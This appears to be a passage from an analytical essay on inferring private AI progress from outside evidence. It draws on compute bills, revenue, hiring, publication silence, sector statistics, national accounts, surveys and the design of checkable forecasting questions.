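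The limit is far above any likely value. If all of the central estimate of $5.6 billion had gone into running models, it would have paid for about 650,000 H100s at $2 an hour. Todd guesses that one H100 can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, so Anthropic would have had 6.5 million AI workers running around the clock, more than a thousand for each employee. Most of the money must have gone to experiments, abandoned training runs and tests of new models.

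An estimate based on use per employee shows how loose the limit is. If 3,000 employees each used $500 of computing power a day (both figures are invented), they would use about $270 million in six months, or 3% of the budget. Even an outsider who knew the accounts perfectly couldn't tell whether the actual share was 3% or 30%.

That gap could close quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling roughly every month. Starting from 3% of the budget, monthly doubling would reach the central figure of $5.6 billion in four to five months. A year of it would multiply use by 4,096. Such growth has to slow down soon or take chips from experiments and customers, so a forecaster shouldn't extend it for long. Still, it is the most direct evidence in this section that internal use is growing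 much faster than the supply of chips.

### When spending jumps

Anthropic's computing bill rose from about $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $9.9 billion in the third. As a share of revenue, it rose from 48% to the 58% reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). Someone looking for hidden work might take the increase as a sign of a secret research push.

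Higher computing prices offer a simpler explanation. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added the third-quarter results on November 2. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reported that $5.0 billion of the quarter's computing came from short-term deals that cost "significantly more" than long-term ones. If the premium was 50%, Anthropic paid about $1.7 billion extra, which would explain almost all of the rise in the share. The accounts would therefore look much the same with or without a research push.

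The largest number in the filing is the roughly $895 billion that Anthropic has committed to purchases and leases over about two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly over 20 years, that would be about $45 billion a year, not far above the $39 billion annual rate at which it was already spending in the third quarter. The payments probably won't be even, but the total reflects the length of the contracts more than any secret use for the chips.

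The trend is clearer over longer periods. Epoch AI estimates that spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, which has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026. If the share of spending going to each use stayed the same, the upper limit on Anthropic's internal use, measured in dollars, would also grow fourfold a year.

### What revenue misses and what it tracks

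Revenue doesn't measure how much an AI company uses its own models, because the company doesn't pay itself for them. If Anthropic's engineers used a billion dollars' worth of Claude in a quarter, Anthropic's revenue wouldn't rise, and it could fall if they used chips that would otherwise have served customers.

Revenue does include other kinds of non-public use, because partners with restricted access to a model pay for it, as do trading firms and drug developers that keep their methods private. By the end of September, about 250 customers had each brought Anthropic more than $10 million in the previous twelve months. The accounts show that these customers found Claude worth paying for, but they don't show how the customers used it.

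For released models, revenue is a good indicator because it is hard to fake, which is why Todd calls it his favourite "benchmark". Companies can tune a model to a test, but customers are unlikely to keep paying more for a model that doesn't help them. Competition also tends to keep prices below what the work is worth to the buyer, so revenue is more likely to understate the value of released models than overstate it.

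Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, about 12 times the figure a year earlier. Most of it came from charging for tokens, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), so revenue depends closely on how much customers use the models. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

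In the spring, Todd had asked whether Anthropic could keep growing tenfold a year or would fall back towards OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Repeating the third quarter's 47% growth for a year would give about 4.7-fold growth (1.47⁴), which favours the second answer, but one quarter is little evidence. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, without which growth would have been 52%. Anthropic may also have had too few chips to meet demand. In an informal analysis in June, Epoch AI estimated that the world's supply of tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold. When a company sells everything it can produce, its revenue tracks its chip supply and prices more closely than the quality of its models.

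Chip rental prices are a related signal, and unlike revenue, they respond to internal use. They had typically fallen by about 30% a year, but rose by 30% in the four months before Todd wrote. Developers wanting more chips for secret research would push prices up, but so would millions of new customers.

Revenue is also a poor basis for estimating how much computing power customers use. In 2025, Anthropic spent about 60 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue. At that ratio, serving customers would have cost $9.8 billion in the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.3 billion. That is more than Anthropic spent on all computing. It actually spent under $3 billion on serving customers, or at most 18 cents per dollar of revenue. Serving customers had become much cheaper relative to revenue, unless the two sources define customer use differently.

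Revenue comparisons can also mislead because companies can count similar sales differently, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes. If a customer spends $100 on Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the whole $100 as revenue and then pays the cloud company. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only $20 of a similar sale and didn't pay for the computing, so the same customer spending could make Anthropic look five times as large as OpenAI.

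### Job advertisements

Companies have to recruit before they can build, so job advertisements can reveal a plan early. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of those posted by Anthropic and OpenAI. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed a plan to set up its own data centers (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A company with such a plan needs people who can buy power, design cooling and manage construction. AI developers that only rent chips have little use for them, so a cluster of advertisements for these jobs is good evidence that a developer plans to set up its own data centers.

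The number of job advertisements is much less useful, because one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none, and companies approach the most sought-after researchers privately. It is also unclear whether hiring would rise or fall if AI started doing much of a developer's research. The company might need fewer researchers, or it might hire more because each one had become more productive.

Revenue per employee has the same weakness. In May, Epoch AI put it at about $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI, more than at any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000, and suggested that the companies' own use of AI might be one reason. But a company that sells tokens can also double its sales by renting more chips, with hardly any new staff.

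### The missing physics papers

Sometimes the sign of secret work is that information has stopped appearing. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being hit by a neutron. Early in 1942 Flyorov went to a library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and hardly anything else on nuclear fission. The leading American and British fission physicists had stopped publishing on it. Flyorov concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

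He had good reasons. Physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939, so their silence was very unlikely to mean they had lost interest. Journals were still printing papers on other areas of physics, even though the war had disrupted research in general. No company was selling reactors, so there was no commercial reason to hide the results.

Even so, the silence was weaker evidence than Flyorov thought. American physicists had begun voluntarily withholding fission papers in 1940, to keep them from Germany, before their government had committed to building a bomb. The missing papers showed that experts considered the subject dangerous, but not how much progress anyone had made toward a bomb. By the time Flyorov wrote his letter, Soviet intelligence already had better evidence, including British findings that a bomb was feasible. It is unclear how much the letter influenced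 Stalin's decision to restart the work later that year.

### Why silence means less in AI

AI companies publish less about their methods than they used to. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months to protect its position.

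Both companies were selling the products concerned, and would have guarded their methods whether their private models were far ahead or barely ahead. Suppose Flyorov had initially put the chance of a serious secret programme at 10%, and the chance of fission papers disappearing at 90% with such a programme and 10% without one. Their disappearance would have raised his estimate to 50%. If the chance of AI companies publishing less is 90% with a large hidden advance and 80% without one, seeing them publish less would raise the same 10% estimate only to 11%. These rates are invented, but commercial secrecy clearly makes the two rates for AI companies similar.

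AI companies have also kept publishing results while hiding how they got them, whereas in 1942 the results disappeared as well. In October, OpenAI released its 722 mathematics manuscripts but not the model that wrote them. A forecaster who counts papers from AI companies could therefore see plenty of activity but learn little about the methods behind it.

A gap in publishing on a single subject would be better evidence. Suppose a company stops publishing on one subject but continues on most others, its specialists in that subject stop publishing anywhere, and it advertises for more of them. General commercial secrecy doesn't explain why only one subject was affected, and the job advertisements make it less likely that the company gave up on the work. If a company drops a benchmark from its model reports, that could be a similar clue, but models may have become too good for the test to be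 informative. This is less likely if rivals still report scores well below the maximum, though the company may only be hiding a bad result.

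## Estimating economic effects that outsiders cannot observe

Chips, accounts and job advertisements are mostly evidence about AI developers. But much of AI's economic effect will depend on other organisations, including trading firms, armed forces and drug companies, which have reasons for secrecy too. A forecaster who can't observe how they use AI can still work out where an effect would first become public and how long that would take.

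| Area | First public sign | Likely delay | Why the sign can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading and finance | Returns that funds report to investors | Weeks or months, but possibly never for firms that trade only their own money | Luck and rising markets can look like skill |
| Military and intelligence | Contracts and budgets | Days for an announcement, over a year for the paperwork, sometimes decades for results | Spending doesn't show what a system achieved |
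| Drug discovery | New drugs entering human trials | A few years, with several more before approval | Most drugs that enter trials fail |
| Industrial research | Patent applications | Usually 18 months after filing, but possibly never if the company keeps a trade secret | Most patents are worth little |

### Trading and finance

Financial firms are among the heaviest users of AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, reports that about 30% of them used it at the end of 2025, compared with 18% of all US firms. In a separate survey, 63% of financial workers used generative AI at work, compared with 41% of all workers. Neither figure distinguishes a bank that drafts emails with AI from a fund that chooses its trades with it. Funds have little reason to disclose how they use AI. A consultancy, Agecroft Partners, rather than a fund, wrote Traders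 Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming Hedge Fund Investment Processes* (2026).

Hedge funds' returns become public sooner than their methods, but the returns are hard to interpret. *Hedge funds on track for another stellar year on AI boom* (Sen, 2026) reported that the boom had lifted results across most investment strategies. However, a fund can profit from an AI boom by owning chipmakers' shares, without using AI at all. Two other results from the first half of 2026 suggest that the gains may not have come from using AI. Quantitative funds, which trade on computer models and should find AI easy to adopt, struggled during the industry's best first half in 13 years, according to *Record half widening divide* (Knab, 2026). The 100 largest funds, which can best afford private AI systems, returned 6.0%, compared with 7.0% for the wider industry, according to Hedgeweek's *Largest hedge funds lag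 behind wider industry in H1 2026*.

Six months of returns can't settle the matter. Suppose a private AI system adds one percentage point a year to a fund's return, and that the return otherwise varies from year to year with a standard deviation of eight points. For the average gain to reach two standard errors, an outsider would need

(2 × 8 ÷ 1)² = 256 years of results.

If the system added five points a year, about ten years would be enough. The fund's own staff could find out much sooner, because they can compare thousands of individual trades made with and without the system.

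Even a hugely profitable trading system might hardly affect gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of a country's output. GDP excludes gains from changes in asset prices, and much of a trader's profit comes from other traders' losses.

### Military and intelligence work

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The public learned little about the terms until September 2026, when The Intercept published documents it had obtained through a lawsuit. Many of the roughly 400 pages were heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to intelligence and warfighting. The prototypes became the basis of tools now used on classified networks.

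The four contracts together were worth at most $800 million, less than 0.1% of a yearly defence budget of roughly $1 trillion. Their price is a poor measure of their effect, because software that improves the choice of targets could matter far out of proportion to its price, and an expensive system could sit unused.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon provides better evidence of use. Anthropic insisted on limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused them and began replacing Anthropic's models. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of the classified work off Anthropic's models. Emil Michael, a senior official, said that relying on a single model had been a mistake. The military must have been using frontier models for real classified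 work, or it would have had little to move.

Another official described how people can have access to AI but benefit little from it. At home, with a paid Claude subscription, this official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, GenAI.mil, didn't let staff build agents or connect a model to their email. The twelvefold difference is one person's estimate of their own speed, so it deserves no more trust than the similar figure from Anthropic's Slack poll. But the restrictions are specific and would reduce the value of any model, however capable.

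Successful uses of AI might not appear in economic statistics either. Statisticians value most government services at what they cost, because nobody sells them. If AI lets 1,000 intelligence analysts do the work of 2,000 on the same budget, the measured output of government stays the same. The results may also remain secret for decades, as GCHQ's work on cryptography did.

### Drugs and industrial research

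No drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment on which the FDA should decide in early 2027. Its discoverer, Nimbus, used both machine learning and physics-based simulations, so whether it counts as an AI-discovered drug is disputed. Zasocitinib was in human trials before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so its approval would be evidence about the methods of that period but almost none about the models that drug companies use now.

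Investors have moved much faster. Dogum's *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* noted that the drug discovery company Isomorphic had raised $5 billion and that Anthropic and OpenAI had entered biotechnology. Dogum was still highly doubtful that AI would cure most diseases within ten years. Some investors have probably seen private results, but their funding is evidence only of what they expect, not that the drugs work.

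Trials explain most of the delay. By the FDA's figures, the first phase takes several months, the second up to two years and the third between one and four years. About 70% of drugs pass the first phase, 33% the second and 25% to 30% the third, so the share that passes all three is between

0.70 × 0.33 × 0.25 = 5.8% and 0.70 × 0.33 × 0.30 = 6.9%.

If AI let a company start trials of ten drugs a year instead of five, outsiders could notice within a year or two. Companies usually announce such trials, although US law doesn't require them to register most first-phase ones. Approvals would rise years later, and only from about 0.3 a year to 0.6, so a forecaster who waited for them would have trouble telling the change from luck.

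More trials could also mean only that AI produces mediocre candidates cheaply. The success rate in the second phase, when researchers first learn whether a drug seems to work, is a better test of quality. In *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, Bilodeau (2026) examined some of the most closely watched AI drugs for evidence of their quality, but a few drugs are too small a sample. Even if 10 of 20 AI-designed drugs passed the second phase, well above the usual 33%, 20 ordinary drugs would do at least as well about 9% of the time.

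Other industrial research has no equivalent of a public trial. A chemical company that finds a better catalyst with AI may patent it, and outsiders can usually read the application after 18 months. If the company keeps the catalyst secret, the only signs may be lower costs or a growing market share, both of which have many other possible explanations.

### How national accounts record AI

GDP is the sum of value added across the economy. A company's value added is the value of what it produces minus the value of its intermediate inputs, which are the things it buys from other companies and uses up. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) uses simplified examples to explain how the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) treats AI.

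- If a telephone company pays $100 for a customer service program that includes AI, the purchase counts as investment and adds $100 to GDP.
- If it builds the program itself, with $50 of research and $50 of software development, the accounts again record $100 of investment, even though nobody sold anything.
- If a software company pays $25 for a three-month licence to an AI code generator, the $25 is an intermediate input. The company sells a program for $100, so its value added is $75. The other $25 belongs to the AI provider.

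None of these entries measures how much AI helps. In the last example, the software company pays $55 in wages and keeps $20 as profit. If the code generator lets it write the same program with half the labour, wages fall to $27.50 and profit rises to $47.50, but value added is still $75. The company's output per hour of work has doubled, yet GDP rises only when the freed workers produce something else. As Highfill and colleagues point out, the gain from AI should be part of the company's profit, but it can't be separated from the rest in the accounts.

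In-house software is even harder to value because it has no sale price, so statisticians rely largely on what it cost to make. If AI halves the cost of developing the telephone company's software, the recorded investment can fall from $50 to $25 even though the program is the same. A price index could correct for this, but only if it captured the fall in costs.

When an AI developer uses its own model, the national accounts include only the costs, such as rented chips and salaries, some of which may count as investment in research or software. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis bases its research figures on surveys of spending, so if a researcher's output doubles while salary and other costs stay the same, measured research doesn't rise.

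Statisticians are trying to improve the figures, mainly those on AI production. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (2026) notes that BEA's tables distinguish three kinds of blade for powered circular saws but have no category for AI alone. Changing the underlying surveys would take many years. A guidance note from the UN Statistics Division found that the international accounting standard didn't define AI. The 2025 revision of that standard will count as an asset the data that companies collect for their own use. *Toward Economics Statistics On* (Santiago Calderón, 2026) prepares for this change in the US accounts.

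In June, the director of the Bureau of Economic Analysis promised to release experimental statistics on the size of the US AI economy within the year (Arora 2026). These would cover activities such as building data centers and developing algorithms, but not how much AI's users gain. Meanwhile, the Census Bureau planned to drop a question about software spending from one of its main business surveys, and the Foundation for American Innovation urged it to keep the question and add one about AI.

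The construction boom is already clearly visible in economic data. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, describe data centers as the backbone of the industry. In December, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that US investment in AI hardware is now $697 billion a year above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of GDP. This estimate measures what companies have spent in the hope of future benefits.

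### The productivity J-curve

Official figures can miss the effects of a new technology even at companies with no secrets. In what Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the productivity J-curve, productivity (output per unit of input) first looks lower than it is and later seems to grow faster than it does. Syverson (2026) explains in *Understanding AI and Productivity* that this happens because companies invest in things the accounts rarely record, such as retraining staff and reorganising work.

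Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce one unit of output a year, and it assigns ten of them to spend a year redesigning its work around AI. Measured output falls to 90 units, so productivity seems to have fallen by 10%. But if the redesign is worth as much as the work those ten would otherwise have done, the company has still produced the equivalent of 100 units, ten of them in a form that statisticians don't count.

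The next year all 100 employees return to their usual jobs and, thanks to the redesign, produce 112 units. Measured productivity rises by 112/90 − 1 = 24%. Part of the gain is the return on the previous year's investment, but the statisticians never recorded that investment, so they attribute the whole gain to higher productivity.

These errors can be large and last a long time. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) reports that, for computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated true productivity to be 15.9% above the official figure by 2017. Syverson writes that official figures can understate productivity for well over a decade. There is some evidence of the same pattern with AI. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Census data showing that companies that adopted industrial AI had production disruptions at first, and that most later improved.

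The J-curve is a good reason not to treat weak productivity growth as proof that AI does little, but weak growth isn't a sign of hidden gains either, because a useless technology would also produce it. As an invented example, suppose weak growth is 80% likely in the early years of an important technology and 90% likely with an unimportant one. A forecaster who gave the technology a 50% chance of being important should lower that to 47% after seeing weak growth. Direct evidence of the unmeasured investment, such as the hours staff spend on retraining and redesign, would be much more informative.

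### What surveys find and miss

Surveys avoid some of these accounting problems by asking people whether they use AI, but the results vary widely. Allen compares three US surveys from late 2025 whose results range from 18% to 78%. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a further survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. More recent figures come from the Census Bureau, Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) and McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*.

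| Survey | Date | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | December 2025 | US businesses that use AI | 18% |
| Census Bureau | Reported December 2026 | US businesses that use AI | 25% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | US workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Gallup | Third quarter of 2026 | US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
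| Four-country executive survey | November 2025 to January 2026 | Businesses that use AI | 69% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | November 2025 | US workers whose employer uses AI | 78% |
| McKinsey | 2026 | Companies that report any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% |

Estimates of AI adoption vary mostly because surveys count different things. Only 0.9% of US firms have 250 or more employees, but they employ 56% of workers. If all of these large firms used AI and no other firm did, the adoption rate would be 0.9% of firms, or 56% weighted by employment. In Census Bureau data, the rate is 18% of firms but 32% weighted by employment, according to the abstract of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026).

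Estimates of AI adoption also depend on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services, and just under 10% said yes. It then asked about AI in any business function, and the figure rose to about 18%. Plotting the two series as one would make the change in wording look like a sudden rise in adoption. From December 2025 to May 2026, the rate stayed between 17% and 20%, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

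None of these adoption rates measures how much a business depends on AI. A bakery that writes its newsletter with Claude and a developer whose models lead a quarter of its research would each count as one business that uses AI. Most use is limited. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux et al., 2026) found that 57% of businesses with AI used it in only one to three functions, most often in sales and marketing. In the Survey of Business Uncertainty, 35% of respondents used AI for no more than an hour a week, and Gallup found that only 16% of employees used it daily. The Census supplement's 117,000 responses make its sampling error small, but its response rate was only about 10%, so the businesses that answered may not be representative.

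Workers don't always tell their employers that they use AI. Early surveys found a fair amount of this undisclosed use. Allen doubts that it still explains much of the difference between surveys of workers and surveys of firms, because executives now report high use themselves. But undisclosed use could still hide productivity gains. If an employee secretly uses AI to finish eight hours' work in four and takes the rest of the day off, the employee gains four hours of free time, but the employer's output and recorded hours stay the same.

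McKinsey's 37% comes closer to measuring an economic effect, and it hasn't risen since the previous survey. But it includes companies with tiny effects, and it misses gains that companies pass on to customers because of competition. If every law firm used AI to halve the cost of preparing a contract and cut its prices by the same amount, clients would benefit, but the firms might truthfully report no effect on profit.

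Businesses' own plans are quite useful for forecasting ordinary adoption. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* found that adoption was at first slower than businesses had predicted, then faster, and recently close to their predictions. In the latest Census figures, adoption was 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier, and 28.2% of businesses expected to be using AI within another six months. A company with a secret AI system has no reason to mention it in such a survey, and if it did, it would add only one to the number of businesses that report using AI.

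### Would powerful AI already show in the statistics?

A common argument against rumours of very capable private models is that economic statistics would already show their effects. The argument depends on how many people use those models.

Suppose a private model doubles the output of 5,000 researchers whose work is worth $1 million each a year. That adds

5,000 × $1 million = $5 billion a year.

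Goldman's estimate of hardware investment implies that US GDP is about $33 trillion, so the $5 billion gain is 5/33,000 = 0.015% of GDP. With the rounder figure of $30 trillion that Axios (2026) uses, it is 0.017%. A 0.1% error in GDP would be $33 billion, more than six times the gain. Employment figures are also imprecise. In December, the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimates of job growth for September and October by a combined 78,000, over 15 times the number of researchers in the example.

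The actual effect on the statistics would probably be smaller at first, because the accounts value research largely by what it costs. The extra $5 billion might not appear until the company sold something the research had made possible. Official figures therefore couldn't show this doubling, and its absence from them is almost no evidence against it.

Larger assumptions make the gain easier to detect. If each researcher's work were worth $10 million, the gain would be $50 billion, or 0.15% of GDP, which would still be hard to detect. If ten companies also had similar models, the gain would be $500 billion, or 1.5%. Statisticians would probably notice an increase that large once the value reached the market, though they might not be able to say what had caused it.

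### Broad effects and the limits of adoption

The same arithmetic casts doubt on claims that AI has already transformed the economy. Suppose AI has made the workers who produce a fifth of US output 50% more productive. If they work the same hours and customers buy what they make, GDP should be 10% higher, an increase of about $3.3 trillion a year. An effect of that size would have to appear in output, prices or employment.

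US output per hour has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, up from about 1.5% a year in the 2010s. If AI caused the whole increase, about 0.7 percentage points a year for four years, it had raised productivity by about 2.8% by mid-2026, worth $0.9 trillion a year. AI's actual contribution is probably much smaller. Syverson notes that the acceleration began when investment in AI was still small and after new businesses and job changes had also become more common.

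Comparisons between industries are consistent with a modest effect. Industries that used more AI tended to contribute more to the acceleration, but the relationship is too weak to rule out chance. It becomes more than twice as strong without retail, which improved a lot while using little AI. Syverson warns, however, against dropping an industry because it is inconvenient. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) also found faster growth where adoption was higher, but a small set of industries accounted for most of the national gains, and AI adoption explained little of the shift.

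Prices provide some evidence that AI is affecting the economy. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, found that industries with more AI charged lower prices, partly because they spent less on labour and materials. A related study, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, found that AI was associated with higher productivity, but this result was less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

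The effect on employment is also small so far. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. In June, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries. A year of such losses would be under 0.1% of US jobs. The layoff count misses companies that quietly stop hiring, and companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Lichtenberg also reports that Goldman considered the wave of AI layoffs delayed. Building data centers had raised construction employment to an estimated 319,000 jobs above its normal trend.

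The J-curve could explain why part of AI's effect is unmeasured, but it is a weak defence of a claim as large as a 10% gain. For most of that gain to be unmeasured, the missing benefits would have to exceed $2 trillion a year within about four years. The 15.9% gap for computers was larger, but it built up over decades.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI resembles electricity or the internet, whose benefits took decades to spread, so even very capable models may affect the economy slowly. Companies first have to turn a new method into a useful product, and then people have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the flow of work. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, testing and regulation slow adoption further. *The AI Buildout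 and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) describes a similar sequence, in which technology improves and gets cheaper, then investment and adoption follow, and measurable productivity gains come last.

The Pentagon official's four-hour tasks and the years of drug trials fit this view. So does the Census adoption rate, which rose by about seven percentage points in a year. At that pace, it would take another five years to reach the 60% that computing and publishing firms have already passed. But Narayanan and Kapoor wrote before AI agents could do much professional work. Agents may remove some of the obstacles by writing the software that connects them to a company's existing systems. A model such as Claude Fable 5.2 may also require less reorganisation than an electric motor did, because a client can hand it a whole project. It can match professionals on 41% of the freelance projects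 in the Remote Labor Index.

Adoption is also much less of an obstacle inside the companies that build the models. The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview hardly delayed Anthropic's staff, who were used to working with Claude. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a stronger reason to expect slow GDP growth than to expect slow progress in AI research. But a drug that a private model designs in a day still has to go through years of trials, and a better catalyst is worth little until a factory uses it.

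## Turning the evidence into a forecast that can be checked

If a private model designs a successful drug in 2027, outsiders might hear about it in 2028, and patients might not get the drug until the 2030s. A prediction that AI would "be able to design drugs by the end of 2027" could be right or wrong, depending on which event counted. A forecaster should ask separately when a model with the ability exists privately, when a company releases one, and when an economic effect appears in published figures.

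The table does this for the even vaguer question of when AI will be much better than it is now. "Much better" here means 18 ECI points above the best public model. At the illustrative steepness of 0.2, such a model would solve half the tasks in a set where today's best public model solves under 3%.

| Event | Question | Who could settle it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model exists privately | By the end of 2027, will any developer's staff be using a model at least 18 points above the best public model of December 2026? | An evaluator with inside access, or the developer in a later report | Possibly years late; void if still unknown at the end of 2029 |
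| A model is released | By the end of 2027, will a model on general sale score that high? | Epoch AI | Early 2028 |
| An effect is measured | By the end of 2029, will the Bureau of Labor Statistics report that US output per hour grew by at least 4% over four quarters in which total output also rose? | The Bureau, in its first published figures | By the end of 2029 |

Even the release question should specify that both scores being compared come from the same edition of the index, because Epoch AI revises old scores. It scored Fable 5 at 161 points in June and later changed that to 162.5.

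The productivity question doesn't mention AI because nobody could settle what had caused the growth. It also requires total output to rise, because output per hour can jump in a recession, when companies cut their least productive work first.

### What existing questions measure

Many questions on forecasting platforms depend on what a company announces. Struct, a site that lists prediction markets, shows one on whether OpenAI will announce by the end of 2026 that it has created artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* gives the rules of a similar market covering every company. An explicit claim to have achieved AGI counts, but a claim of "AGI-like" abilities doesn't. The prices on that page imply a 64% chance of such a claim before 2029.

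A forecasting question about whether a company will claim to have AGI could resolve yes on an unfounded claim, and it would resolve no if a company had AGI and kept quiet. One such question on the forecasting site Metaculus was *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI* (RyanBeck, 2024). The crowd put the chance at 1%. The answer was no, which shows only that no major lab made the claim.

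A few questions are about hidden events. Manifold's *Will we find out by 2026 that OpenAI abandoned an attempt*, which concerns a discarded training run for GPT-5, stood at 7%. One trader commented that people probably wouldn't find out even if it had happened. The 7% is therefore the chance that OpenAI abandoned a run and the press reported it. If the press reports one in four such cases, 7% is consistent with a 28% chance that OpenAI abandoned a run.

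Developers can also leave a question without an answer. Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* is about a test that OpenAI runs on its own models. The question resolves as "ambiguous" if nobody publishes a result in 2026.

Questions about releases are easier to settle, and traders prefer them. Accrue lists a group of markets on which day OpenAI will make its next frontier release, with $10.1 million traded, about 130 times as much as on an OpenAI announcement of AGI. Some of that money may come from people who know the answer. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* reports that companies are scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information. A sudden move in a release market may therefore reflect a leak, though outsiders can't distinguish that from a reaction to a rumour.

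Release questions can still combine two events. Orrery's *Will the next GPT model released by OpenAI debut at a score* sets a threshold of 1460. The answer is "No" if the model scores lower or if OpenAI releases nothing by the deadline. If a release has a 60% chance and a released model has a 70% chance of scoring that high, the forecast should be 42%. Most of the doubt is about the release, but a reader might take it as doubt about the model's ability.

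Vague terms also make a forecast hard to check. FutureSearch, which publishes machine-written forecasts, gave OpenAI a 9% chance of releasing a model "widely regarded as a 'step change'" before the end of 2026. The question also requires a lead on most major benchmarks for at least four weeks, but it doesn't list the benchmarks. FutureSearch warned that even an industry-leading model might not meet the question's wording.

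### Answers that arrive years late

A forecast about a private model involves at least three dates: when the forecaster made it, when the event happened, and when outsiders learned of it. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) makes a similar distinction, because Metaculus may record an answer well after the event. A forecaster should save every estimate with its date. Someone who says in 2028 that a model probably existed in 2027 is estimating a past fact, perhaps with the help of leaks, and shouldn't get the same credit as someone who predicted it in 2026.

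The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where yes is 1 and no is 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the answer is yes and 0.49 if it is no. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Scoring becomes unfair if yes and no answers aren't equally likely to come out. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to each of 100 questions about private models, and the true answer is yes for half of them. The public eventually learns of 40 of the 50 successes but only 10 of the 50 failures, because few companies publish what their models couldn't do. If the forecaster voids the rest, 80% of the settled answers are yes. The accurate forecast of 50% then scores 0.25, while an overconfident 80% scores

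0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

Counting every unsettled question as a no causes the opposite bias, since only 40 of the 100 answers would then be yes.

Ideally, someone with inside access would settle a batch of questions on a fixed date, whatever the answers are. A developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of its internal scores every quarter and reveal the scores a year later, much as Anthropic did with software flaws it had found. The developer couldn't alter the figures undetected, and outsiders would notice if it withheld the scores from a bad quarter.

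The question also has to specify a number and whose estimate of it counts. In November, METR judged it "plausible" that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold, but that judgment can't settle a yes-or-no question about whether they had.

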